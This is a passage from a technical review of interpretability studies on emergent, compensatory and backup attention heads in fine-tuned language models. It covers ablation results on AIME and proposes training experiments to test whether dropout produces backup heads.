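| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues say that removing the emergent heads consistently lowers performance, but it did so only in the smaller model. In the larger model, both AIME scores rose. An AIME year has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem and the larger model's rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is four. These results are too noisy to show how much either model depends on its emergent heads.

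Removing about ten emergent heads hurt the fine-tuned models more, often bringing their scores close to zero. This shows that the models depend on the heads' output, but not that the heads are specific to reasoning, since removing the trivia heads had the same effect on the smaller distilled model. Zero ablation can also disrupt performance on any task.

A head that is new to a circuit may have been too weak to be included before, or it may have been a backup that a search of the intact model missed. In the search Park and colleagues ran before the further training, the clean prompt contained an ordinary answer and the corrupted prompt a reasoning-style answer. They swapped the two for the search afterwards, and some heads may have entered the circuit because of this change. When they amplified the fine-tuned model's new heads by 30% in the original model, its scores changed, so those heads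 were already active before the training. Park and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Prakash and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model to keep track of objects mainly strengthened mechanisms it already had.

Park and colleagues also describe some heads as compensatory, but unlike the backups in GPT-2 small, these heads respond to a change in how the model is used, not to the loss of other heads. Qwen3-8B lets users turn off its written reasoning, and when the researchers did so, many more heads joined the circuit. Removing some of them raised the score on four of five benchmarks, including AIME 2024 (from 30.0 to 36.6). With up to 64 attempts per problem, though, the intact model did slightly better, so the extra heads may help it try more varied solutions.

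### The missing comparison

Checkpoints show when a head acquires or loses a function, and ablating the head at each checkpoint shows when the model depends on it. But to learn why training produced a substitute, researchers have to change the suspected cause during training and keep everything else the same.

Singh and colleagues identified causes of slower learning in a small model by intervening during training. Besides training with one active head, they used clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training. Clamping all but one part of the induction circuit let them watch that part learn alone. More kinds of image slowed the learning of the matching step, and more labels slowed the learning of the copying step. They did not use these experiments to study backup heads.

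Researchers could test the dropout explanation by training pairs of models with the same architecture, data and starting weights, using dropout in only one model of each pair. They would need several pairs, each with different starting weights, because models that start from different weights can use different heads for the same task. They would then remove the primary heads from each model and measure how much performance it loses when the remaining heads cannot respond. If dropout encourages backups, this loss should be larger in the models trained with it. None of the studies above made this comparison.

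Testing whether natural dropout causes spare heads requires a different experiment, in which researchers briefly disable whole heads in some training runs but not others. If the runs with disabled heads produced more backups, that would show that occasional failures can cause them. Researchers would still have to measure how often ordinary training breaks a head while the model needs it, since losing a head whose function has already moved elsewhere would not train the model to keep a spare.
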